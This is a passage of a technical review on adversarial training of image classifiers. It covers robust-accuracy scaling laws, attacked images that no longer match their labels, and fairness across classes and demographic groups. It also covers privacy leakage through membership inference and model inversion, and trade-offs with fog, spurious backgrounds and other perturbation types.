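$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the loss on test pictures, counting both clean and attacked versions. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. In the full version, B and E also depend on how realistic the generated pictures are.

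The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic training images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which would keep 25,000 of the chips AI companies were using at the time busy for 3,000 years. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best model. The prediction is very uncertain because it goes so far beyond the experiments, and it assumes network designs and training methods stay much the same.

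The formula was more reliable near the data it was fitted to. According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of the size on more images, and its robust accuracy was about a percentage point higher. Some of the computation that robustness seemed to require was therefore wasted.

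### Attacked pictures that no longer show their label

A limit near 90% might mean that the attack changes what some pictures show. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals. They were about 25% less accurate on the attacked versions. Assuming they would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

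Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 pictures, 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed anything recognizable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else.

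In these cases, the attacked picture belongs to another class but keeps its old label, so robust accuracy counts the network's answer as wrong even when it matches what the picture now shows. Zhang and colleagues' stripes have this problem. The problem also weakens Yang and colleagues' evidence that CIFAR-10's classes are far apart, because they measured only pictures in the dataset, and the attack can create others that people assign to another class.

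Invalid pictures explain only part of the failure. Removing all 727 of them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The network still fails on 1,902 pictures that people could usually recognize. Removing the same 727 pictures from other networks' tests wouldn't be quite fair, since an attack on a different network would alter each picture differently.

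Attacks can also produce pictures that no longer match their labels during training, according to preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues. If an attack makes a picture of a deer look like a horse, adversarial training still teaches the network to call it a deer. This could lower accuracy on real horses, so an attack that produced only pictures that still match their labels might reduce the loss of clean accuracy as well as improve the measurement of robustness.

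The study is small, and the three people knew what it was for. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, so a change of 8 steps in every pixel can hide much of the little detail they have. This is too little evidence to conclude that robust networks now fail mainly where people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently labelled differently, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust classifiers agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

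### Training on a billion pictures

Until recently, most adversarial training on ImageNet used its 1.28 million training pictures and networks with at most about 200 million weights. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used up to a billion weights and more than a billion pictures from the web. To limit the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with attacks of one or two steps, then finished with a short stage of full-size pictures and three-step attacks. The table shows results at a budget of 4/255, with robust accuracy measured by a 20-step attack. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are increasingly large versions of one design.

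| Network | Largest training set | Computation, relative to first row | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION, 400 million | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
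| ViT-H | DataComp, 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Enlarging the network helped much less when the training set stayed the same. Trained only on ImageNet, ViT-H used more than three times as much computation as ViT-L and was just 0.2 points more robust. Adding the web pictures raised ViT-H's clean accuracy by nearly seven points and its robust accuracy by more than 13, though the model also trained for longer.

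Their largest network reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for the previous best. It took 12 times as much computation, and would have taken about 250 times as much without the shortcuts. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar robust accuracy of 71.54% using generated images.

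A clean accuracy of 83.9% is slightly above the median for the ordinary networks in Bunzel's ImageNet comparison, but those networks are mostly much smaller and were trained on far less data. To measure how much accuracy robust networks still lose at this scale, we would need an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same billion images, and Wang, Li and colleagues don't report one.

*Double Visual Defense* has the same weakness. Its robust version of CLIP took about a week to train on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. It correctly classified 74.8% of ImageNet pictures without having trained on that dataset, and 60.0% under attack. OpenAI's ordinary CLIP scored 76.6% and 0%. The paper claims "little-to-no cost" in accuracy on clean data, but the robust model is larger and learned from different pictures and captions, which could offset a real loss from robust training. On satellite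 photographs, the robust model scored only 37.8%, while the ordinary models all scored above 61%.

### Where the loss remains

More data and computation have recovered much of the clean accuracy that robust networks used to lose on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and some of what they lost on ImageNet. They have helped robust accuracy less. Under AutoAttack, the best networks still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures and more than half of CIFAR-100 pictures. Some of the CIFAR-10 failures come from invalid pictures, but the rest are real mistakes, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that removing them through scale alone would take an infeasible amount of computation.

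The loss of clean accuracy also remains large for anyone who can't train on this scale. *Generalist++* (2025) proposes a training method that needs no extra data, but it raised the clean accuracy of a robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet only from 64.02% to 65.48%. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) used a single graphics card to adversarially train a network on CIFAR-10 after it had been pretrained on ImageNet. It reached 85.04% clean accuracy and 43.60% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, both slightly below the figures that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. The sparse method that Wang, Ding and Wang propose updates only about 5% of the weights, which saves memory, but it still has to generate the attacks and so needs as much computation as updating all of them.

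## Whether robust training treats groups and classes unequally

The accuracy losses described so far are averages. A network that loses ten percentage points may get slightly worse at everything, or much worse at cats and hardly worse at cars. Researchers discuss such differences as a matter of fairness, whether the model is less accurate on some classes (the labels it chooses between) or works less well for some groups of people, such as women or Black people. Members of the same group may have different correct labels.

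Most of the evidence concerns classes rather than groups of people, and much of it comes from CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images where unequal accuracy is not unfair to anyone. Differences between classes can still be dangerous. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that a traffic-sign recognizer with good average accuracy might be very unreliable on one sign.

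### Cats and cars

Xu and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once against PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has equally many pictures of each class, so differences in class size can't explain the results. The table shows the share of pictures each network got wrong for the two classes hardest after ordinary training and the two easiest.

| Class | Unaltered, ordinary training | Unaltered, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
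|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

On unaltered pictures, the accuracy gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points. The researchers saw the same pattern with a wider network, images of house numbers, an ℓ2 budget and randomized smoothing.

After ordinary training, the network already got cats wrong about six times as often as cars, though they describe the differences at that stage as negligible. Adversarial training roughly tripled both error rates, so the ratio hardly changed. But if each mistake does harm, the difference in percentage points matters more than the ratio, and adversarial training added 23.5 mistakes per hundred cats and only 4.3 per hundred cars.

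Under attack, the ordinary network misclassified every picture, so its accuracy was equal across classes. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack for every class in the table, but far more for cars than for cats. Judged by equality alone, the ordinary network would be better here, even though it protects no class.

### Why the harder class loses more

The wider gap might be only a side effect of lower average accuracy. To test this idea, Xu and colleagues studied a simple problem in which the average hardly needs to change. Two equally common classes form bell-shaped clouds of data, and one cloud is K times as spread out as the other:

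$$x \sim \begin{cases} \mathcal{N}(\theta,\; K^2\sigma^2 I) & \text{if } y = +1 \\ \mathcal{N}(-\theta,\; \sigma^2 I) & \text{if } y = -1 \end{cases} \qquad \theta = (\eta, \dots, \eta),\quad K > 1$$

The more spread-out class is harder to classify because more of its points lie near the other class. The best linear classifier gives every feature the same weight, with or without an attacker, so the only choice left is where to put the boundary.

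Suppose, for example, that there is one feature, and that the compact class is centred on −3 with a standard deviation of 1 and the spread-out class on 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary with the fewest errors is at −0.78, nearer the compact class. Now let an attacker shift any input by 1 towards the boundary. That is a full standard deviation for the compact class but only half of one for the spread-out class, so the attack does more damage to the compact class. Moving the boundary to −0.34 minimises errors under this attack, giving the compact class more room and the spread-out class less.

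| Boundary | Compact class, unattacked | Spread-out class, unattacked | Compact class, attacked | Spread-out class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.78 (ordinary) | 1.3% wrong | 3.0% wrong | 11.0% wrong | 8.3% wrong |
| −0.34 (robust) | 0.4% wrong | 4.7% wrong | 4.8% wrong | 12.1% wrong |

The average error without an attack rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%, but the gap between the classes more than doubles. Xu and colleagues prove that the boundary moves in this direction for any budget smaller than η. The example doesn't fully match CIFAR-10, where errors on unaltered cars rose instead of falling. The example explains why robust training might favour the easier class, but the general loss of accuracy must have other causes.

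### Larger budgets

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained networks with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 and tested them all against attacks of up to 20/255. The table gives the robust accuracy of one network, ResNet-50, under a one-step attack of 16/255.

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
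| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Here the weaker classes lost some protection, while the average rose by 12 points. Anyone who looked only at the average would choose the largest budget, which was worst for cats and deer. However, an attack of this size on such small pictures may also make some cats hard for people to recognize.

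Ma and colleagues measure unfairness by the variance of robust accuracy across classes, which grew with the training budget for every network and attack they tried. They also prove that it must grow in a linear problem much like the one above. Some of the growth in their experiments was hard to avoid, because average robust accuracy started near zero, where classes can't differ much. Under a twenty-step attack, ResNet-50's average was 3.3% at the smallest training budget and 23.9% at the largest. The typical difference between classes fell from about four-fifths of the average to about half.

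### Scoring each class separately

A published robust accuracy doesn't show which classes are weak. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, propose a way to check finished models class by class without running any attacks. Each picture x with the correct label y gets a score

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{\,p_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} p_j(x),\; 0\,\Big\},$$

where p stands for the model's outputs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is therefore the correct label's lead over its nearest rival, multiplied by a constant, or zero if the model is wrong. Averaging it over each class gives a profile of the model.

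Shah and colleagues present the score as a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter the answer. That claim is doubtful for an ordinary network, because a lead guarantees such a bound only if there is a limit on how fast it can shrink as the input changes, and the formula uses a fixed constant in place of that limit. Dividing all of a model's raw outputs by the same number also changes the score, although it leaves every decision, and therefore the boundary, unchanged. It is safer to treat the score as a measure of confidence that tends to go with robustness. Its rank correlation with RobustBench's results on CIFAR-10 was 0.66, or 0.87 after the researchers tuned the scaling.

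The profiles match the earlier results on which classes are weak. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of 17 robust CIFAR-10 models, and dogs had the lowest in the other four. The models were trained with many different methods, so Shah and colleagues attribute the weakness to the data, in which cats and dogs look alike while vehicles are distinctive. Two of their five ImageNet models scored zero, to three decimal places, on their weakest class.

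They also report that the gap between the best and worst classes tends to be larger in models with higher overall scores, and see this as a conflict between robustness and fairness. Their own figures allow a more favourable reading, because the more robust models were mostly fairer if fairness is judged by how well the weakest class does. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gap, 0.11, scored only 0.05 on its weakest class. The model at the top of the RobustBench ranking had a gap of 0.33, but it scored 0.28 on its weakest class, cats, which was higher than the other model's score on any class. On ImageNet, inequality relative to the average fell steadily as robust accuracy rose.

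### Helping the weakest classes

Xu and colleagues also designed a remedy meant to keep each class's error within a few points of the average. It treats natural error (mistakes on unaltered pictures) separately from boundary error (correct answers that an attack can reverse). The procedure starts with a network that is already robust and sets aside 300 training pictures of each class for checking. If the network's natural error on cats is more than, say, 5 points above the average, the procedure increases the weight of that error in the loss in proportion to the excess. It does the same for boundary error, trains the network further on the reweighted loss, and checks again.

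Reweighting worked for natural error but not for boundary error. When the researchers gave the deer class's boundary error up to 4.5 times the normal weight, that error fell, but the model misclassified more unaltered images of deer. They therefore tried class-specific budgets, attacking the weaker classes with larger changes during training, up to 16/255. The table compares the error rates on CIFAR-10.

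| Training method | Unaltered, average | Unaltered, worst class | Attacked, average | Attacked, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| TRADES, set for high robustness | 19.6% | 39.1% | 49.3% | 77.6% |
| Reweighting | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| Class-specific budgets | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| Both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

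Reweighting alone lowered average robustness by 1.2 points but cut the worst class's error by about ten points, with or without an attack. The combined method had better average robustness than standard adversarial training, probably because it trained some classes against larger attacks. Compared with TRADES, a stricter baseline, its average robustness was 3.4 points lower and its robustness for the worst class was 8.1 points higher. On pictures of house numbers, the combined method beat both on unaltered images and protected the worst class better, though TRADES had a slightly lower average error under attack.

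None of the versions met its 5-point target on the CIFAR-10 test images. The researchers also measured robustness only with PGD, and a stronger set of attacks would probably have found more errors.

Later methods are similar. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* adds a penalty on the variance between classes, and *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) describes others that adjust the attacks or training settings for each class, or train directly for the worst one. *DAFA* (2024) argues that moving a hard class's boundary with similar classes helps it more than moving its boundary with distant ones. For cats, moving the boundary with dogs would help more than moving the one with ships.

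Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the classes. A few points of average robustness may be worth losing to recognize pedestrians better, but perhaps not to recognize cats better.

### People who are easier to attack

Groups of people can also differ in how easy they are to attack. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, compare how far each group's inputs lie from the nearest point where the model's answer changes. If d(x) is this distance for an input x, then the "robustness bias" for a group P at distance τ is

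$$RB(P, \tau) = \big|\,\Pr(d(x) > \tau \mid x \in P) - \Pr(d(x) > \tau \mid x \notin P)\,\big|,$$

counting only inputs that the model classifies correctly. They illustrate this with two classifiers that are both right about every point. With one, an attacker can reverse the answer for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. With the other, the figure is 30% for both groups. An audit that only compared error rates would find no difference between the classifiers.

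Nanda and colleagues then tested common networks on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, race and gender. The networks had to guess each person's age group, a task the researchers consider flawed. Nobody can compute the exact distance from an image to a deep network's decision boundary, so they used attacks to estimate an upper limit and randomized smoothing to estimate a lower one. By the smoothing estimate, faces labelled Black tended to be closer to the boundary in every network, and faces labelled Asian farther from it. In one example, a small change to the image altered the network's answer for a Black woman, but a change of the same size had no effect for a white man.

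The size of the differences varied between networks, so the data can't be the only cause. Networks pretrained on ImageNet showed some bias after a single pass through the face data. But most of these networks had only ordinary training, so the study shows that groups can differ in vulnerability but doesn't show that robust training makes this worse. Being easy to attack isn't always a disadvantage, since it may help someone who wants to hide from a face-recognition system.

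### When robust training helps fairness

A model that seems fair on ordinary inputs can treat groups very differently when those inputs change slightly, as Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*. Robust training might therefore make a model's treatment of groups more stable. In *Fast & Fair*, Minch, Vu and Warren (2024) report that robust training improved fairness on several datasets, though only for linear models.

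*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) examines this with Adult, a public dataset of 45,222 people. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex was not an input to the models, but the researchers used it to compare results for men and women. The attacker could change six numbers, including age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

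The researchers measured fairness in two ways. *Demographic parity* compares the share of men and the share of women whom the model labels high earners. *Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison, but only among people who actually are high earners. The table shows results for a small neural network, and a positive gap means the rate is higher for men. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else.

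| Training | Balanced accuracy, unattacked | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Parity gap, unattacked | Parity gap, attacked | Opportunity gap, unattacked | Opportunity gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the parity gap | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 | −8.7 | −9.8 |

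The attack widened the ordinary network's parity gap by 5.6 points, but the adversarially trained network's by only 0.6. Robust training kept the attack from making the disparity much worse, but left the original disparity almost unchanged. For a linear model, it may have increased unfairness as measured by the opportunity gap. That gap rose from 12.2 to 17.3 points on unattacked data, though the gaps varied by four or five points across only three runs. Rivas and Frank also cite earlier work by Sooksatra and Rivas in which adversarial training increased a related measure of unfairness on the same data.

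To reduce the original disparity, Rivas and Frank limited how much the model's average scores for men and women could differ during training. This roughly halved the parity gap but reversed the opportunity gap, so that the model identified high-earning women more often than high-earning men. With the tightest limit, the opportunity gap under attack reached −22.5 points.

The limit causes the reversal, not robust training. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are high earners, and a model identifies them perfectly. The opportunity gap is zero, but the parity gap is 20 points. To reach parity at 30 in each group, the model has to miss at least ten high-earning men and wrongly include at least ten women. If it misses only ten men and still finds all 20 high-earning women, the opportunity gap becomes −25 points. In the experiment, too, most of the change came from labelling fewer men as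 high earners, with a small increase for women.

Fairness limits might also make a model easier to attack. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) argues that they reduce the average distance between the data and the decision boundary. The network in the table showed no sign of this. The limit lowered balanced accuracy by about three points with or without an attack, and the share of correct answers that the attack reversed stayed at about 3%. Adversarial training may have offset the effect. Testing this would require a comparison with a network that has the fairness limit but only ordinary training, which Rivas and Frank say still needs to be done.

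### Evidence from real decisions

Guessing people's ages from photographs or their incomes from old records does not involve making decisions about them. Rivas and Frank stress that Adult, the income dataset, is a historical benchmark. Their attack also changes numbers without considering whether a real person could change them or would have a reason to.

None of these studies compares an ordinary and a robust version of the same model on real loan applicants, patients or travellers. Such a comparison would have to record each group's errors and their consequences, such as a refused loan or a missed diagnosis. It would also need to estimate how often anyone attacks the system, because if attacks are rare, a group that loses accuracy on ordinary inputs does so in exchange for protection it seldom needs.

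The results for cats and cars can't replace this evidence, because a class consists of inputs with the same correct answer, whereas a group of borrowers includes people who will repay and people who won't. Moving the boundary so that the model predicts repayment less often may deny loans to some members of the group who would have repaid and to others who would have defaulted. The effect on the group depends on how many of its members are near the boundary and which answer is correct for them, neither of which can be worked out from class averages.

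## What robustness costs in privacy and in resistance to other changes

Robust training may also harm the people whose data a model was trained on. One way to measure this is membership inference, an attack that tests whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, a successful attack could reveal that someone had been a patient there.

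### Finding out who was in the training data

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer the same when a training picture is slightly changed. This stability often doesn't extend to new pictures, so it can reveal which pictures the network was trained on. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks on 96.1% of its training pictures but only 46.6% of test pictures. If we guessed "training picture" whenever the network withstood an attack, we would be right about 96.1% of the training pictures and 53.4% of the test pictures, or about 75% of an equal mix.

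Song and colleagues used a network's confidence to guess whether a picture had been in its training set. They were right 75.7% of the time with a robust network and 57.4% with an ordinary one, where random guessing gives 50%. Their accuracy rose with the largest perturbation allowed in training, from 66.5% at 2/255 to 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. They also removed 60 training pictures, ten at a time, and retrained the networks. The robust network's confidence in the removed pictures changed more than the ordinary network's, which suggests that it had relied more on individual pictures.

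The cause seems to be overfitting, meaning that a network fits its training pictures much better than new ones. On a dataset of clothing pictures, the attacker's accuracy was 50% to 53% against three training methods for certified robustness, compared with 57.1% against ordinary training. The certified networks fitted even their training pictures poorly, so there was little difference for an attacker to detect. On a small set of face photographs, which the networks could fit more closely, one of the same methods raised the attacker's accuracy from 55.9% to 76.1%. Networks that learn from millions of generated pictures may therefore leak less about any real one, but Song and colleagues didn't test any such networks. They also don't prove that robust training must reveal which pictures a network was trained on.

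Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe the relationship between robustness and privacy as an open question, citing some work in which the two reinforce each other and some in which they conflict. They study keeping many equally accurate models and switching to another when someone finds an attack on the one in use. On a dataset of criminal defendants, more varied collections of models withstood attacks better, but anyone who saw the whole collection could reconstruct the training data more accurately. This loss of privacy comes from disclosing several models, so it doesn't show that making a single model robust also reduces privacy.

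### Reconstructing faces

In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a face-recognition model uses an image generator to produce pictures that the model recognizes as a particular person. Researchers measure leakage as the share of these pictures that a separate classifier identifies as that person.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* presents evidence against the common explanation that models leak because they store too much about their training pictures. When a network memorized faces with randomly assigned labels, the attack produced poor likenesses. Another network was trained without 97.8% of the pixels in its training pictures, yet its leakage was 59.2%, almost as high as the 63.4% for an ordinary network of similar accuracy.

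The researchers propose that leakage depends on which features a model uses. Non-robust features help a model identify a person but look like noise to us, so an attacker needs to recover robust features, such as the shape of a nose, to get a recognizable face. If this is right, the property that let Santurkar and colleagues generate pictures from a robust classifier is also a privacy risk.

The researchers tested the idea by using AutoAttack to measure the robustness of 18 models, some with no privacy defence and others with one of three defences. Every model scored zero at the usual perturbation budget of about 8/255, so the researchers used much smaller budgets. The table shows results for one network design on one set of celebrity faces.

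| Privacy defence | Leakage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0025 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 95.8% | 12.2% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 12.1% | 84.7% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 0.6% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all 18 models, a formula based on clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three budgets predicted leakage closely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.952 (1 would be a perfect fit). A one-percentage-point reduction in leakage was associated with a loss of 0.31 points of robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0025 and 5.4 points at 0.0005, though the plausible range for the second figure ran from 2.9 to 58.3. Clean accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction.

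With so few models, a formula with several adjustable numbers can fit well partly by chance. The pattern also has exceptions: on a second set of faces, for example, the same network design with MID leaked slightly less than the undefended version but was more robust at a budget of 0.0025. Even that budget is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness, so the defences reduced resistance only to minute changes. At the usual budget, none of the models had any resistance, with or without a defence.

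A correlation can't show that non-robust features cause the fall in leakage, so the researchers also changed the features directly. Their method, anti-adversarial training, makes a small change δ that pushes a picture x of one person towards the label y′ of someone else, then rewards the network for answering y′:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y')\Big]$$

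The first part of the loss keeps the network accurate on ordinary pictures. The second trains it to use non-robust features, much as Ilyas and colleagues did with pictures that looked mislabelled. The researchers trained ten networks and used the second part on a randomly chosen half. Average leakage was 84% without it and 6.5% with it. This is good evidence that moving a network towards non-robust features reduces leakage under this attack, but it doesn't show that making a network more robust than usual increases leakage.

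A follow-up study, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026), included adversarially trained networks among the 13 kinds of model it compared, nine of which had privacy defences. At first the results contradicted the theory, because these networks leaked less than ordinary ones. The researchers suspected that the usual way of measuring leakage was at fault.

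Some defences had mainly disrupted the standard attack's search. Simple changes to the attack raised leakage in 25 of 26 combinations of model and dataset for one network design. With a defence called NegLS, leakage rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

The other problem was that the judge itself might depend on non-robust features, so Smith and colleagues had an adversarially trained judge score the same reconstructed faces. These results come from the standard attack.

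| Training of the attacked network | Leakage, ordinary judge | Leakage, adversarially trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial, smaller budget | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial, larger budget | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Whether adversarial training protects or harms privacy here depends on the judge. Each judge identified more faces from networks trained the way it was, and Smith and colleagues treat neither as the truth. They also used a separate network to measure the distance between the reconstructed and real faces. The reconstructions from the network with the smaller budget were closer to the real faces than the ordinary network's, but those from the network with the larger budget were farther away. Asking people which faces they recognize would be a more direct test.

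Smith and colleagues also fitted the formula to the undefended models and the three original defences, then used it to predict leakage for the other models. The pseudo-R² rose from 0.598 to 0.740 with the stronger attacks and the robust judge. The relationship therefore holds beyond the original defences, though less closely. It remains an observed pattern, and they leave open whether a practical defence could prevent reconstruction without losing robustness.

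### Fog and other coarse changes

Adversarial training can make a network worse at handling changes that weren't designed to fool it. In a 2019 experiment, it cut accuracy on pictures with simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. It also lowered accuracy on pictures with altered contrast.

This happens because adversarial attacks and fog affect different parts of a picture. Suppose a network can recognize an animal either by its fur, where neighbouring pixels differ by about 5 steps of brightness, or by its dark body against a pale background, a difference of 60 steps. An attacker who can change each pixel by 8 steps can erase or reverse the pattern in the fur but hardly affects the larger contrast, so adversarial training teaches the network to rely on that contrast. Fog instead brightens whole regions and can wash out much of the difference between the animal and the background. Some of the fur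 pattern may survive, but the network has learned to ignore it.

Tests that added wave patterns to pictures support this account. Adversarial training improved resistance to patterns that varied over short and medium distances but reduced it for patterns that varied slowly across the picture. Ordinary networks can get a lot of information from fine detail. One identified half of the pictures in ImageNet after a filter had removed everything except fine detail, leaving images that looked plain grey to people.

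These results are empirical, and nobody has proved that a robust network must do badly in fog. But they are a serious concern for systems such as self-driving cars, which will probably encounter fog more often than attacks.

### Misleading backgrounds

A related problem arises when a pattern in the training data later stops holding. In a standard example, most training photographs of water birds show them in front of water. A classifier that relies on the background will make mistakes when a water bird is on land. Adversarial training may increase this reliance, because a small perturbation can't remove the water from a photograph.

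Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied when this happens in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. In their simplified problem, a linear classifier is given two features. The core feature, like the bird's shape, always matches the label, apart from random noise. The misleading feature, like the background, matches it in, say, 95% of training examples but only half of the test examples. Each feature's values form two bell-shaped clouds, and the feature is easier to use when its clouds are farther apart.

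When the misleading feature was easier to use and strongly linked to the label, adversarial changes to the training data reduced accuracy on the balanced test set under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. With an ℓ∞ budget, these changes could improve accuracy if the misleading link was only moderate, or if it was strong but the core feature was easier to use. Part of the reason is that an ℓ∞ attacker can shift both features by the same amount, which does more damage to the feature with the smaller gap between its clouds. If the bird's shape has the smaller gap, the classifier learns to rely more on the background.

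Wang and colleagues proved a formula for the best classifier after a single round of attacks on the training data, then solved it for a range of values to find these patterns. Standard adversarial training gave similar results on artificial data. They didn't test photographs, where it is hard to measure how easily a classifier can use each feature. Their results show that the conflict depends on the data, even in a very simple problem.

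### Conflicts between kinds of attack

Robustness to one kind of attack can also reduce robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. It can arise between attacks whose size is measured by different distances, and between such attacks and spatial changes such as rotation.

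The problem Tsipras and colleagues invented, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, helps show why. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the average of the weak features point to the wrong label, but can't reverse the strong feature. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2, which limits the total of all the changes, can spend it all on the strong feature and change it from +1 to −1. Spending the same budget on the weak features would shift their average by only 0.0002, too little to matter.

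| Classifier uses | No attack | Every feature shifted by up to 0.06 | Changes totalling up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Combining the features doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the strong feature is +1 and the weak ones point to −1. The true label may be +1, with the weak features attacked, or −1, with the strong feature attacked. The classifier must give the same answer in both cases, so no classifier can withstand both attacks on much more than half of all inputs.

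Tramèr and Boneh found similar conflicts in experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When they trained a digit classifier against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, its robust accuracy was only 50%. They attribute part of the low accuracy to training that made the gradients less useful to the attack without making the network robust, so a better training method might raise it. The proof shows that some conflict must exist in their simple setting, but not how large it must be for real images.

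### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can also become too stable, so that its output stays the same after a change that alters the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and networks that were too stable still classified it as a 3.

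A simplified version of one of their examples shows how training can cause this. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The true label is the sign of x₁. In ordinary inputs, x₁ is 0.5 or −0.5. x₂ is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in 95% of the training and test data, because whoever collected the data left out unusual cases. In the wider world, it matches only about half of the time. Now suppose an attacker lowers x₁ in an ordinary input.

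| Input (x₁, x₂) | True label | Classifier that uses x₁ | Classifier that uses x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1), ordinary | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (0.1, 1), x₁ lowered by 0.4 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (−0.4, 1), x₁ lowered by 0.9 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

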